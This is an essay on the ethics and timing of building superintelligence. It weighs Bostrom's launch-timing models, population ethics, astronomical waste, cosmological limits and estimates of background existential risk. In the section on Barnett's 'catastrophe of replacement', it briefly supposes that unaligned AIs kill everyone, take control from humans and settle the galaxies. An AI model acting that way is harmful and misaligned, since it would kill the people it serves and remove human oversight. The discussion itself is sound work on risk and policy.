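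Suppose that nobody dies in the launch, but there is some chance that everyone gets 1,400 years of a life as bad as ordinary life is good. Launching then improves our prospects only if that chance is below about 49%. If the bad life is ten times worse, the limit is about 9%. A prioritarian would set both limits lower, because the victims of a bad launch would be far worse off than anyone waiting for a good one. So giving priority to the worst off favors speed only if we are fairly confident that a launch won't leave people even worse off than the worst off are now.

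### What the 97% figure hides

One LessWrong commenter noticed a footnote where Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. The go/no-go model would therefore approve a plan that was certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, but the original gamble, a 97% chance of killing everyone, seems worse in one respect, because the plan's survivors could have children and carry on human culture.

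Bostrom answered that he meant the model to show only that, under the stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

Both replies are reasonable, but the problem remains in the more elaborate models. As the commenter pointed out, if the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic timing model is when the chance of killing everyone is still 32%. A few more decades of research would bring that chance close to zero, but most people now alive would be dead by then, and the model counts nobody else.

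### Wanting humanity to continue

People alive now may want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculations leave out concern for future generations, which Häggström himself has. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint on LessWrong, writing that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and perhaps want to live in a world they understand.

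People's wishes about what happens after they die can count even on a person-affecting view. Suppose a retired teacher has spent forty years on a history of her town and hopes that people will still read it in two hundred years. If everyone dies next year, she loses her life and her hope for the book is never fulfilled. Extinction is therefore worse for her than an ordinary death, even if we don't count the unborn readers.

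Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences. He replies that concern for family probably cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. He says the survival of humanity belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he hasn't done.

The first reply is better than the second. When two living people care about each other, their concerns may well balance. But the teacher's future readers don't exist yet, so they have no preference for a quick launch to balance her wish for humanity to survive.

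Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thinks these wishes are very strong, and compares the paper's outlook to that of someone who would kill anybody to stay alive. He points out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste safely, and leave large debts to later generations. Another commenter mentions falling birth rates, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked about human extinction in the simplest way didn't find it uniquely bad.

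This evidence shows that most people value possible future people less than themselves, but not that they are indifferent to extinction. A couple who decide against having children may still be horrified by the idea that nobody will ever have any.

Even a little concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic timing model with people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting extinction risk of 20% and safety research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is eight months for purely self-interested people and eleven years for the slightly generous ones. The longer delay reduces their life expectancy from about 1,120 years to about 1,010 and the chance of extinction from about 19% to 6%.

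Those eleven years of delay might do even less harm than the model implies. The model uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year at every age, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. At that rate, about 24% of the people now alive would die during the wait, compared with about 8% at the actual death rate.

### Consent

A company that launches a superintelligence takes a risk on behalf of eight billion people, including children and people who have never heard of it, whereas a patient who chooses surgery bears the risk himself. Häggström argues that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though he admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all. He guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect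 of living to 1,000.

That is only a guess, and some seriously ill people might name a high number. When Kulveit raised a related point, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but analyzing the tradeoffs can still help. He expects the decision about AI won't come from an especially legitimate process anyway, so he wants to know which way to nudge it.

Consent is a good reason not to launch a dangerous system over most people's objections, but it gives less support to the solved-philosophy requirement. A majority might vote for a launch next year, with every philosophical question still open, or against one after philosophers had answered them all. A ban also affects people who haven't consented to it. A woman dying of cancer could complain that the majority had voted to stop somebody else from finding her cure. Her complaint is legitimate, though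 it seems weaker than that of the victims of a failed launch, since most of us think it is worse to kill people than to fail to save them.

### Getting the benefits without the superintelligence

The solved-philosophy requirement forbids only superintelligence, so it leaves more options than the go/no-go model, in which the only alternative to superintelligence is medicine that hardly improves. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, made this point in a discussion under Dai's 2026 post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, which argues that humans are too flawed to build very powerful AI until they have spent a long time correcting themselves. Ord wrote that the risk of getting to superintelligence "doesn't have to be borne", and that in an ideally managed world we would instead develop "lots of narrower and safer tools", such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics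 program Mathematica.

Tools like these can be very useful without having goals of their own. A program that predicts which molecules will slow the aging of heart muscle doesn't need a theory of what is valuable. But a collection of such programs might not be able to defeat aging, and Ord didn't claim that it could. If researchers had to make the tools steadily more general to do so, they might end up building the advanced AI they were trying to avoid.

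In the go/no-go model, modest medical progress makes little difference. If ordinary research raised our remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the limit would fall only from 97% to 93%. Remaining life expectancy would have to reach 700 years to bring the limit down to 50%. Better medicine matters much more when we can wait and then launch, because more of us would survive the wait. Bostrom imagines that we become confident age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

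In one of his scenarios, a superintelligence with an 80% chance of killing everyone is available immediately, and safety research progresses quickly at first and then slows. With today's death rates, the best delay is about six years. It would be eighteen years if medicine had already cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, or about thirty-four if people also discounted the future half as steeply.

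Dai argued in an online discussion that slowing AI down would be easier to justify if somebody had cured aging, or seemed likely to within a few decades. There might also be less opposition, since the fear of dying probably motivates some of the people who want to hurry. Dai conceded that without that prospect, you need to think the risk from AI is high or care a great deal about the far future to support a pause today, and if you turn out to be wrong, you may have helped commit "a kind of moral atrocity".

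Someone who wants to wait for philosophy has a strong reason to fund research on aging. Bostrom agrees that success in that research would justify longer delays, but notes that progress has been slow. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely a breakthrough is, although he models the progress of safety research in great detail. If there is a good chance of a breakthrough in the next thirty years, his main results overstate how much people young enough to benefit from it would lose by waiting.

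### Poverty

Delay also means that suffering continues. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, lived in extreme poverty (on less than $3 a day) in 2025. An AI that greatly increased the world's output could make food, medicine and housing much cheaper for them.

But the world is already rich enough to end extreme poverty. If these people were a dollar a day below the line on average, closing the gap would cost about $290 billion a year, and the world economy produces more than $100 trillion. Wars and bad governments would make it hard to get the money to everyone who needs it, but the main obstacle is that the people who have the money spend it on other things. A superintelligence would make it easier to be generous, because ending poverty would take a smaller share of our income, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone want to give.

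Poverty has fallen without superintelligence. About 2.3 billion people lived below the poverty line in 1990, and the number has dropped since then, though more slowly in recent years. A delay of several decades would leave some people in poverty who could have escaped it, but poverty wouldn't stay at today's level.

### Farmed animals

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, according to figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. They also kill about a hundred billion farmed fish, though this is a rough estimate because official statistics record fish by weight. Many of these animals live in crowded sheds and tanks. If they can suffer, their suffering may be the harm from delay that affects the most individuals.

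The harm that delay does to farmed chickens is awkward for a person-affecting view to count. Farmers typically slaughter chickens raised for meat at about six weeks old, so no launch date that anyone is discussing would help those alive today. If a superintelligence ended chicken farming in ten years, it would prevent later chickens from existing rather than improve their lives. We can count this as a benefit only if we also claim that creating miserable lives is bad. That claim is very plausible, but it goes beyond the interests of those who exist now or will exist anyway.

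Advanced AI might help end animal farming. It could help companies make meat from cultured cells, or plant-based food that tastes as good as meat and costs less. Many people would probably switch, even if they had never worried about animal welfare.

But people eat animals mostly by choice. Anyone in a rich country can buy beans instead of meat, but few rely on them. A commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that most people say they oppose cruelty to animals, yet keep paying for it, because society expects them to do both. Another proposed that humanity begin with changes that hardly anyone could call unethical, such as ending poverty and replacing factory-farmed meat, but wondered in a footnote whether replacing meat belonged on the list.

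An AI that gives people what they want might make things worse for animals. People have generally eaten more meat as they became richer, and a superintelligence could make them very rich. It could also design farms that crowd in more animals at a lower cost. The technology could help or harm animals, depending largely on whether the people in charge of it care about them.

### Could a hasty launch increase suffering?

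People who want to wait can use this point against the argument for speed. If we launch a superintelligence while we are wrong about which beings matter, it might preserve the suffering we already cause, or add much more.

Even the medical benefits might depend on getting the philosophy right. To find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a week, a superintelligence might test millions of drugs on simulated patients with detailed simulated brains. If those patients can suffer, the search could cause more misery than the disease ever has. Bostrom's model excludes this possibility because he set aside the moral status of digital minds.

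Suppose that launching advanced AI today would end animal farming. If we waited fifty years instead, farmers would slaughter about four trillion more land animals at the present rate. But suppose that a launch today might instead lock in farming at its present scale for a million years, which would kill 80,000 trillion animals. A 1% chance of that is as bad, in expectation, as killing 800 trillion animals, two hundred times as many as would die during the wait. By this rough calculation, waiting fifty years would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of lock-in by more than 0.005 percentage points.

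The numbers are invented, but any calculation like this gives a similar result if the lock-in lasts long enough. For the same reason, the calculation would count just as heavily against waiting if the fifty years slightly raised the chance of lock-in. The argument therefore depends on people having better values after the wait than before.

History gives mixed evidence about whether people act on moral arguments. Over the last three centuries, people came to reject slavery, and many countries passed laws against cruelty to animals. But in the last hundred years, farmers also moved billions of animals into factory farms, while philosophers were publishing some of their best-known arguments against the practice. If delaying advanced AI produced convincing arguments about fish and simulated patients that nobody acted on, the people and animals alive now would have lost a great deal, and neither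 the fish nor the simulated patients would have been helped.

The argument also assumes that a launch would make mistakes permanent. If people could still correct a superintelligence's values later, an early launch with wrong answers might cause decades of terrible suffering, as factory farming already has, but that suffering wouldn't have to last a million years.

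## Does astronomical waste argue for speed or for caution?

On an impersonal view, the people who die while we wait are a tiny part of the loss from delay. In one second, the sun gives off more energy than humanity uses in half a million years, and nearly all of it disappears into empty space, as does the energy from every other star we know of. A civilization with a superintelligence might use that energy to support vast numbers of happy people, so we lose more the later we build a superintelligence.

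Bostrom, who made the astronomical waste argument famous, concluded that we should be careful rather than hurry, although the argument seems to strongly favor speed. He uses the term more narrowly than Dai, to mean only the value lost through delay.

### How many lives a second of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers only the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimates in four steps how many lives its stars could support.

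1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars.
2. Using technology that engineers have already outlined, a civilization could run computers around each star that carry out 10^42 operations per second. All the stars together would provide 10^13 × 10^42 = 10^55.
3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second, and a convincing environment for it adds little. So 10^55 / 10^17 = 10^38 people could be alive at once.
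4. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives. A century lasts about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so this is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, or very roughly 10^29.

Some people doubt that a simulated person could be conscious, so Bostrom also gives an estimate for ordinary biological humans. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people. Each second of delay would mean over 10^13 fewer lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

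Bostrom cares only that the numbers are huge, not that they are exact. He also assumes that the extra lives would be worth living, which he thinks is safe because most people's lives already are.

Someone who isn't a utilitarian could also find these losses alarming if they value friendship, knowledge or art, and think that more of these things is better and that it doesn't matter when they exist. For such a person, settling space a single second earlier seems to do more good than saving everyone on Earth.

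### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

The lives we lose in a year of delay are a tiny fraction of the lives that could still follow. Galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose that their resources will remain usable for one billion years and could support the same number of people throughout. A year's delay then costs a billionth of the total, while extinction costs all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth as much as

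1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

of delay. Bostrom says "over 10 million years", and there are two reasons why the true figure could be higher. The resources may last for several billion years, and a delay costs less if we might fail anyway. If safety work raised our chance of success from 50% to 51%, for example, it would be worth a delay of almost twenty million years.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. By his arithmetic, a delay of the century that Dai thought we might need for philosophy would lose one ten-millionth of the future's value, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than 0.00001 percentage points.

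But this arithmetic shows only how large a reduction in risk would justify a delay. It doesn't show that a century of philosophy would reduce the risk at all, and it would count against waiting if the wait raised the risk by more than 0.00001 percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that the future ends on a fixed date, so that a late start makes it shorter. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord explains that if humanity will last until some outside event destroys it, such as the death of the sun, making all progress happen a year sooner gives us an extra year at the highest level we reach. But if humanity will end through its own actions, perhaps by inventing a weapon that kills everyone, faster progress brings the end forward too. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, which gets you to the best songs sooner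 but means you hear one song fewer. If the end moves with progress in this way, delaying all progress by a year wouldn't waste anything.

### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

Bostrom's billion years is a round number, but physicists can calculate one of the losses from delay fairly precisely. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so light leaving Earth today will never reach sufficiently distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we can still affect things up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of this region shrinks by roughly one light year per year, so we lose about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion.

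| If we leave after | Galaxies we could still reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only about 55 galaxies |

At first, it takes about 50 million years for 1% of the galaxies to move out of reach. If delay had no other downside, it would be worth waiting about 50 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Ord points out that we would also make up for a year's delay if we used it to make spacecraft faster by one part in five billion. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships travelling at nearly the speed of light, so leaving early in slow ships could be a bad mistake.

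The energy that stars radiate while we wait may not matter much either. A star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light. An advanced civilization might turn 5.7% of matter's mass into light by dropping it into black holes, so the starlight it had missed would be a small part of the energy available to it. It might choose to wait, because computers need less energy when their surroundings are colder. In 500 billion years, the same energy might power a trillion times as much computation as today. Ord treats this as an upper limit, since nobody knows whether computers could work reliably at such low temperatures.

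These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy that drives the expansion stays constant. They also leave out competitors. If another civilization is already spreading toward the same galaxies, we could lose much more by starting late.

In the 2026 discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord used these calculations to suggest how long humanity could spend on reflection. He thought thousands of years would be ideal and millions the upper limit, after which we would start to lose "appreciable fractions of the future". By his figures, we would lose a millionth of the reachable galaxies if we reflected for five thousand years.

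Astronomical waste supports premise 4 of the indefinite-delay objection, the claim that we would lose too much by *never* building superintelligence. If we can't settle other galaxies without superintelligence, a permanent ban would mean losing nearly all of them. But astronomical waste gives us almost no reason to reject a delay of a century, or even ten thousand years.

### Does the argument rest on weak assumptions?

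Matthew Barnett, who favors accelerating AI, rejects this whole way of thinking. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he says Bostrom's argument needs four assumptions: that twice the resources are twice as good, that people now alive are replaceable, that a delay wouldn't change how valuable the eventual civilization is, and that we shouldn't discount the future. He finds none of them overwhelmingly compelling.

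You might doubt the first assumption because a second galaxy full of happy people could be much like the first. Bostrom replied in advance that his conclusion still follows if one important part of what is good, such as happiness, keeps adding up. His defenders can add that diminishing returns make the loss from delay even smaller compared with the loss from extinction. Suppose value grows with the square root of the number of galaxies. Waiting 100 million years would lose 2% of the galaxies but only 1% of the value, while extinction would still lose everything.

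But diminishing returns do make people now alive more important. If the best possible future is only a thousand times as good as the next century on Earth, a policy that ruined that century would have to lower existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. On Bostrom's numbers, a far smaller reduction would be enough.

To illustrate the second assumption, Barnett imagines that everyone now alive dies painlessly and a different civilization immediately takes over our work. A total utilitarian would see nothing bad in this, but almost everyone else would. But we could give extra weight to people who already exist and still keep Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom estimates that 10^30 biological humans could live in the supercluster over a billion years, so one percentage point of risk is equivalent to an expected loss of 10^28 lives. Each person now alive would have to count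 for more than a billion billion future people to outweigh that.

But some people would refuse to do this sum at all. A mother wouldn't give up her daughter for any number of strangers who might be born someday, and she wouldn't think her refusal was a mistake. The sum also implies that we should sacrifice everyone now alive if this raised the chance of settling the supercluster by one part in 10^20. Giving extra weight to present people doesn't avoid this implication, so anyone who finds the sacrifice monstrous has a good reason to limit how far they trust the calculation.

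### Would our descendants still want what we want?

Barnett considers the third assumption empirically weak. If we delayed for a million years, culture and evolution would change our descendants enormously, and they might build a civilization we would find worthless. He adds that if human values are so fragile that a slight error in an AI would ruin the future, they are presumably fragile in other ways too.

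Ord notes that it is unclear whether such changes would usually be for the better or for the worse. Our present values may also not be worth preserving as they are. *The most important thing we'll ever do* makes this point about settling space, which might irreversibly spread our moral errors across the universe. One commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested guarding against drift by tying the future to the values people hold in 2026, but then noticed that earlier civilizations with this rule would have made wives obey their husbands forever.

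Barnett's point is still strong against very long delays. Suppose each century of waiting carries a 0.1% chance that humanity's values go permanently wrong. The chance is about 10% over ten thousand years and practically 100% over ten million. We shouldn't treat a ten-million-year wait as safe, even though we would lose few galaxies.

A century of waiting would need to lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points to make up for this danger. That is ten thousand times the reduction Bostrom's arithmetic requires, but someone who thinks a hasty launch has a 10% chance of ending in disaster could still expect a century of good philosophy to reduce the risk by that much.

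### Discounting the future

The fourth assumption affects the numbers most. If we value each year 1% less than the year before, a year's delay makes the whole future worth about 1% less. A one-percentage-point gain in safety then justifies about one year of delay instead of ten million. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that some discounting would not change his conclusion, but only a very low rate justifies long delays. At a rate of one part in a million per year, the same gain in safety justifies a delay of ten thousand years.

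It is hard to justify caring less about people simply because they will live later. If we discount harm by 1% a year, one death today is as bad as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. If a company buried toxic waste that was certain to wipe out a town of 20,000 people in 3026, we would have to judge this less harmful than killing one person now. In the same Forethought essay, Ord calls an argument for faster progress that relies on such discounting "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

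It makes sense to discount for the chance that nobody will be left to benefit. But safety work is supposed to reduce that chance, so it isn't a fixed reason to hurry. Barnett's objection therefore works for people who care less about later lives in themselves, and most moral philosophers who have considered the question think people shouldn't.

### What if AIs settled the galaxies instead?

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) later made a different objection, which applies to AI but not to most other existential risks. He observes that if an asteroid killed everyone, there might never be another civilization on Earth, whereas AIs that killed everyone could go on to settle the galaxies themselves. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but the resources of the universe wouldn't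 go to waste.

He therefore compares the lives AI might take with the lives it might save. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both judgments fit the break-even rate for people now alive, about 0.75 percentage points per year of delay.

A commenter called Denkenberger replied that Barnett's argument works only if a universe run by AIs would be almost exactly as valuable as one run by humans. If it would be 10% less valuable, then by Bostrom's arithmetic, lowering the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point would still be worth a million years of delay. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it. Denkenberger also thought that humans would probably lose control eventually, but pointed out that even a 1% chance of keeping it would leave astronomical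 stakes. Factoring in that 1% chance reduces the worthwhile delay to ten thousand years, which is still longer than people have been doing philosophy.

The AIs' universe might also be better than ours, because they might be happier or kinder than we are. They might equally feel nothing, in which case filling the universe with them would add no conscious experience to it. Barnett rightly argued in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that people can't simply assume that AIs with human-approved goals are more likely to be conscious than AIs without them. But if we can't tell whether being replaced would gain or lose most of the future's value, an impersonal view gives us a strong reason to find out before anything irreversible happens, because on that view waiting loses so little of that value.

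Another commenter pointed out that replacement isn't guaranteed either. Somebody might use an AI to design a disease that kills everyone before machines can maintain themselves. The power stations would then stop working, and the AIs would stop soon afterward.

Barnett also objects more generally that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, when experts can't agree what a housing law will do in twenty. Some very long-range predictions are easy. For example, if everyone dies this century, there will be no humans in a million years. It is much harder to predict that thirty more years of moral philosophy would make a lasting difference to how people use other galaxies. Someone who argues from astronomical waste that we should wait for philosophy needs both kinds of prediction.

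### Who counts

Bostrom's case for caution depends on counting people who don't exist yet, as he acknowledged in his 2003 essay. On a person-affecting view, he argues, if nobody now alive will live long enough to use the resources of other stars, extinction is bad mainly because it would take about 40 years of life from each of us. He thinks this would make it a disaster on roughly the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't outrank everything else.

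Bostrom then argues that we shouldn't be sure we will all die before then. If there is even a 1% chance that somebody cures aging in time, some people now alive might live for what feels like billions of years. More money does little for a billionaire today, but future technology might let people keep turning resources into longer lives and greater mental powers. We could lose this chance through extinction or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. So a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance safety against speed, as he tried to do in detail in 2026, while a total utilitarian should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

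The two views differ greatly on how much delay a reduction in extinction risk is worth. If we count only people now alive, a reduction of one percentage point is worth about sixteen months of delay. If we count everyone who might ever live, it is worth about 50 million years, by Ord's figures for lost galaxies. Choosing between these views is a question for population ethics, not astronomy. Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

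Population ethics is about as unsettled as any part of philosophy. On the total view, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than ten billion people with wonderful lives, which most people find hard to believe. A simple person-affecting view does not easily explain why it would be wrong to create a child who will only suffer. On views that give priority to preventing suffering, an empty galaxy is no loss, and filling it could be a terrible mistake if even a few of its inhabitants were in agony.

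If we give some weight to every view instead of choosing one, and then add up lives, the total view outweighs the others even if we give it only a 1% chance of being right, because it counts so many lives. Many people think a theory shouldn't win just because it puts more at stake, but philosophers disagree about how to prevent this.

We also can't postpone the decision until somebody settles population ethics, because postponing it means waiting. If we wait a century and the person-affecting view turns out to be right, billions of people may have died for the sake of possible people who never had a claim on them. But launching now may risk 10^30 lives to save a few billion, if the impersonal view is right.

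## Does waiting leave humanity exposed to other catastrophes?

The background risk of catastrophe is the one drawback of waiting that an impersonal view can't dismiss as small. Someone with that view could easily accept a century's delay if it meant losing only galaxies. But on the same view, even a tiny increase in existential risk would make the delay a mistake, and a century is long enough for a nuclear war or an engineered plague.

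### Risks that build up and risks we run once

Imagine a family living below an old dam. The dam might burst in any given year, so staying for twenty years is more dangerous than staying for ten. The only road out is icy, and driving it might kill them, but they have to do so only once. Waiting for better weather would make the drive safer but keep them below the dam longer.

The danger from the dam is a state risk, which builds up for as long as a state lasts. The danger from the drive is a transition risk, which people take once, when they move from one state to another. For humanity, living with nuclear weapons is a state risk, and launching a superintelligence is mostly a transition risk.

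Waiting for philosophy may make the launch of advanced AI safer, but the state risks build up in the meantime. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence could reduce them by countering new bioweapons, helping governments avoid wars and warning us about the consequences of major decisions. This assumes that whoever controls it wants to protect everybody. A government that used it to design better weapons would leave the rest of us in greater danger.

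### How dangerous is an ordinary year?

We can put a limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, because humans have survived them for so long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how likely our survival would have been at different levels of risk. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, our chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been one in ten. If we count the two million years since the first members of the genus *Homo*, the yearly risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

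A long history is still some evidence of low extinction risk, even though only survivors can do this calculation. Suppose a species like ours typically died out within a thousand years, and science normally took a million years to develop. The few species that ever had scientists would be the ones that developed science unusually fast, so their scientists would see a short history. In the simplest model that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried, correcting for survivorship less than doubles the limits. The correction would be much larger if science always took the same length of time to develop, but they find that implausible.

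Humanity's long history provides no evidence about dangers our ancestors never faced, so people mostly rely on judgment to assess them. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years from each of several causes.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
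| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and lasting tyranny | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post about the table, suggests that even this is too confident, and that we may not know how many zeros the numbers should have. Also, if we rank many threats using poor guesses of how dangerous they are, the ones at the top will tend to be ones we have overestimated.

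The figure for nuclear war may look low. Ord explains in *The Precipice Revisited* that scientists know of no way for a war with current arsenals to kill everyone, and he has seen no solid account of how it could permanently end civilization. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins agree in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction directly, though they cite a model that predicts over five billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States. The experts disagree more about pandemics. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie call the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 1 in 30.

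In his update, Ord says he thinks climate change is less of an existential threat than he did before, because emissions are well below the worst projections and scientists have mostly ruled out the climate's most extreme responses to them. But he thinks nuclear risk has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in early 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace has left the field.

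In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic method, a four-month tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the organizers rewarded participants both for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. *Forecasting Existential Risks* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%.

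Nobody can score those predictions until 2100, but 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on these. Their record so far therefore gives us no reason to prefer either estimate, 1% or 6%.

### What the years add up to

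To compare these estimates with a wait of any given length, we need yearly figures. Ord's risks other than AI, treated as independent, combine to about an 8.7% chance of catastrophe in a century, or a 91.3% chance of avoiding one. If every year is equally dangerous, the chance of getting through one year is the hundredth root of 0.913, or about 0.9991, so the yearly risk is about 0.09%.

The table below does the same for the other estimates, including one from Metaculus, a website where users make predictions. The newsletter Faster, Please! reported that in February 2025 Metaculus users gave a 9% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about eight of the nine percentage points.

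| Estimate | One year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only, upper limit from the history of *Homo* | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Metaculus users, without AI | 0.013% | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% |
| Median superforecaster, including AI | 0.013% | 0.13% | 1.3% | 12% |
| Median expert, including AI | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.6% | 55% |
| Ord, without AI | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 60% |

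The rows don't measure quite the same thing. Ord counts permanent collapse and permanent tyranny as well as extinction. The tournament figures include AI, so they overstate the background risk. More than half of Ord's total comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, which are the hardest to check. Without those two, his figures fall to 3.6% for a century and 31% for a thousand years.

By all of these estimates, a ten-year wait adds less than one percentage point of risk. By most of them, a thousand-year wait is very dangerous unless people make the world safer in the meantime.

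For people now alive, these risks matter less than ordinary death. About 0.75% of us die each year, so even Ord's 0.09% would raise our yearly risk of dying by only about an eighth. These risks add a little to the case for speed on a person-affecting view, but they make up nearly all of it on an impersonal view.

### Does faster growth make us safer?

Some economists think slowing down is dangerous even if survival is all we care about. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that we could be living in a "time of perils", when we know how to destroy ourselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. If so, faster growth would get us through it sooner. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops this idea in two steps.

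They start by assuming that the danger in any year depends only on how advanced our technology is. The total risk we face is then the danger at each level multiplied by the time we spend there. If technology advances twice as fast, we spend half as long at each level and run half the risk, even though the most dangerous levels arrive sooner. If technology stops advancing, we stay at one level forever, and any constant yearly risk eventually makes a catastrophe nearly certain. Going back wouldn't help either. They point out that if a disaster returned the world to 1924, we would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

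This doesn't explain why more advanced technology would ever be safer, so they next add a government that can trade wealth for safety. A poor society accepts a risky factory because it badly needs the goods. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so they ban dangerous processes and pay for things like pandemic monitoring. The yearly risk rises at first and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution.

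In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if we can buy more safety without becoming poorer than we are now, and if each doubling of our income is worth less to us than the one before. They think the evidence on how people value money supports the second condition.

The gain from speed is modest, though. In their main example, the risk today is 0.1% a year and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead in every technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same reasoning, ten years of complete stagnation would multiply our chance of survival by about 0.99. Even that would be worthwhile if it raised our chance of surviving the launch of a superintelligence from 90% to 91%.

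The model also fits a delay of superintelligence rather badly. In the model, all technologies speed up or slow down together, but the solved-philosophy requirement would hold back one technology and leave researchers free to work on others, such as vaccines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which risky technology speeds up while safety measures improve at their own pace, and the faster progress makes catastrophe certain.

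Their result becomes ambiguous if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than living with them. If each new invention carries the same risk whenever we try it, inventing faster only brings any disaster forward, and the safest course is never to try the dangerous inventions. A superintelligence that is dangerous mainly when it is launched is much closer to this case. Waiting would also give philosophers time to make the launch safer, whereas the example assumes that the risk stays the same.

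Governments might not respond as sensibly as the model assumes, either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. They also say they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth makes us safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, object that the Kuznets curve requires humans to be in charge and able to coordinate. If an AI has taken control, it no longer matters how much people would pay for safety.

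In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good reason not to freeze all technology for a thousand years while philosophers work on these problems, but a much weaker reason to launch a superintelligence in 2030 rather than 2050.

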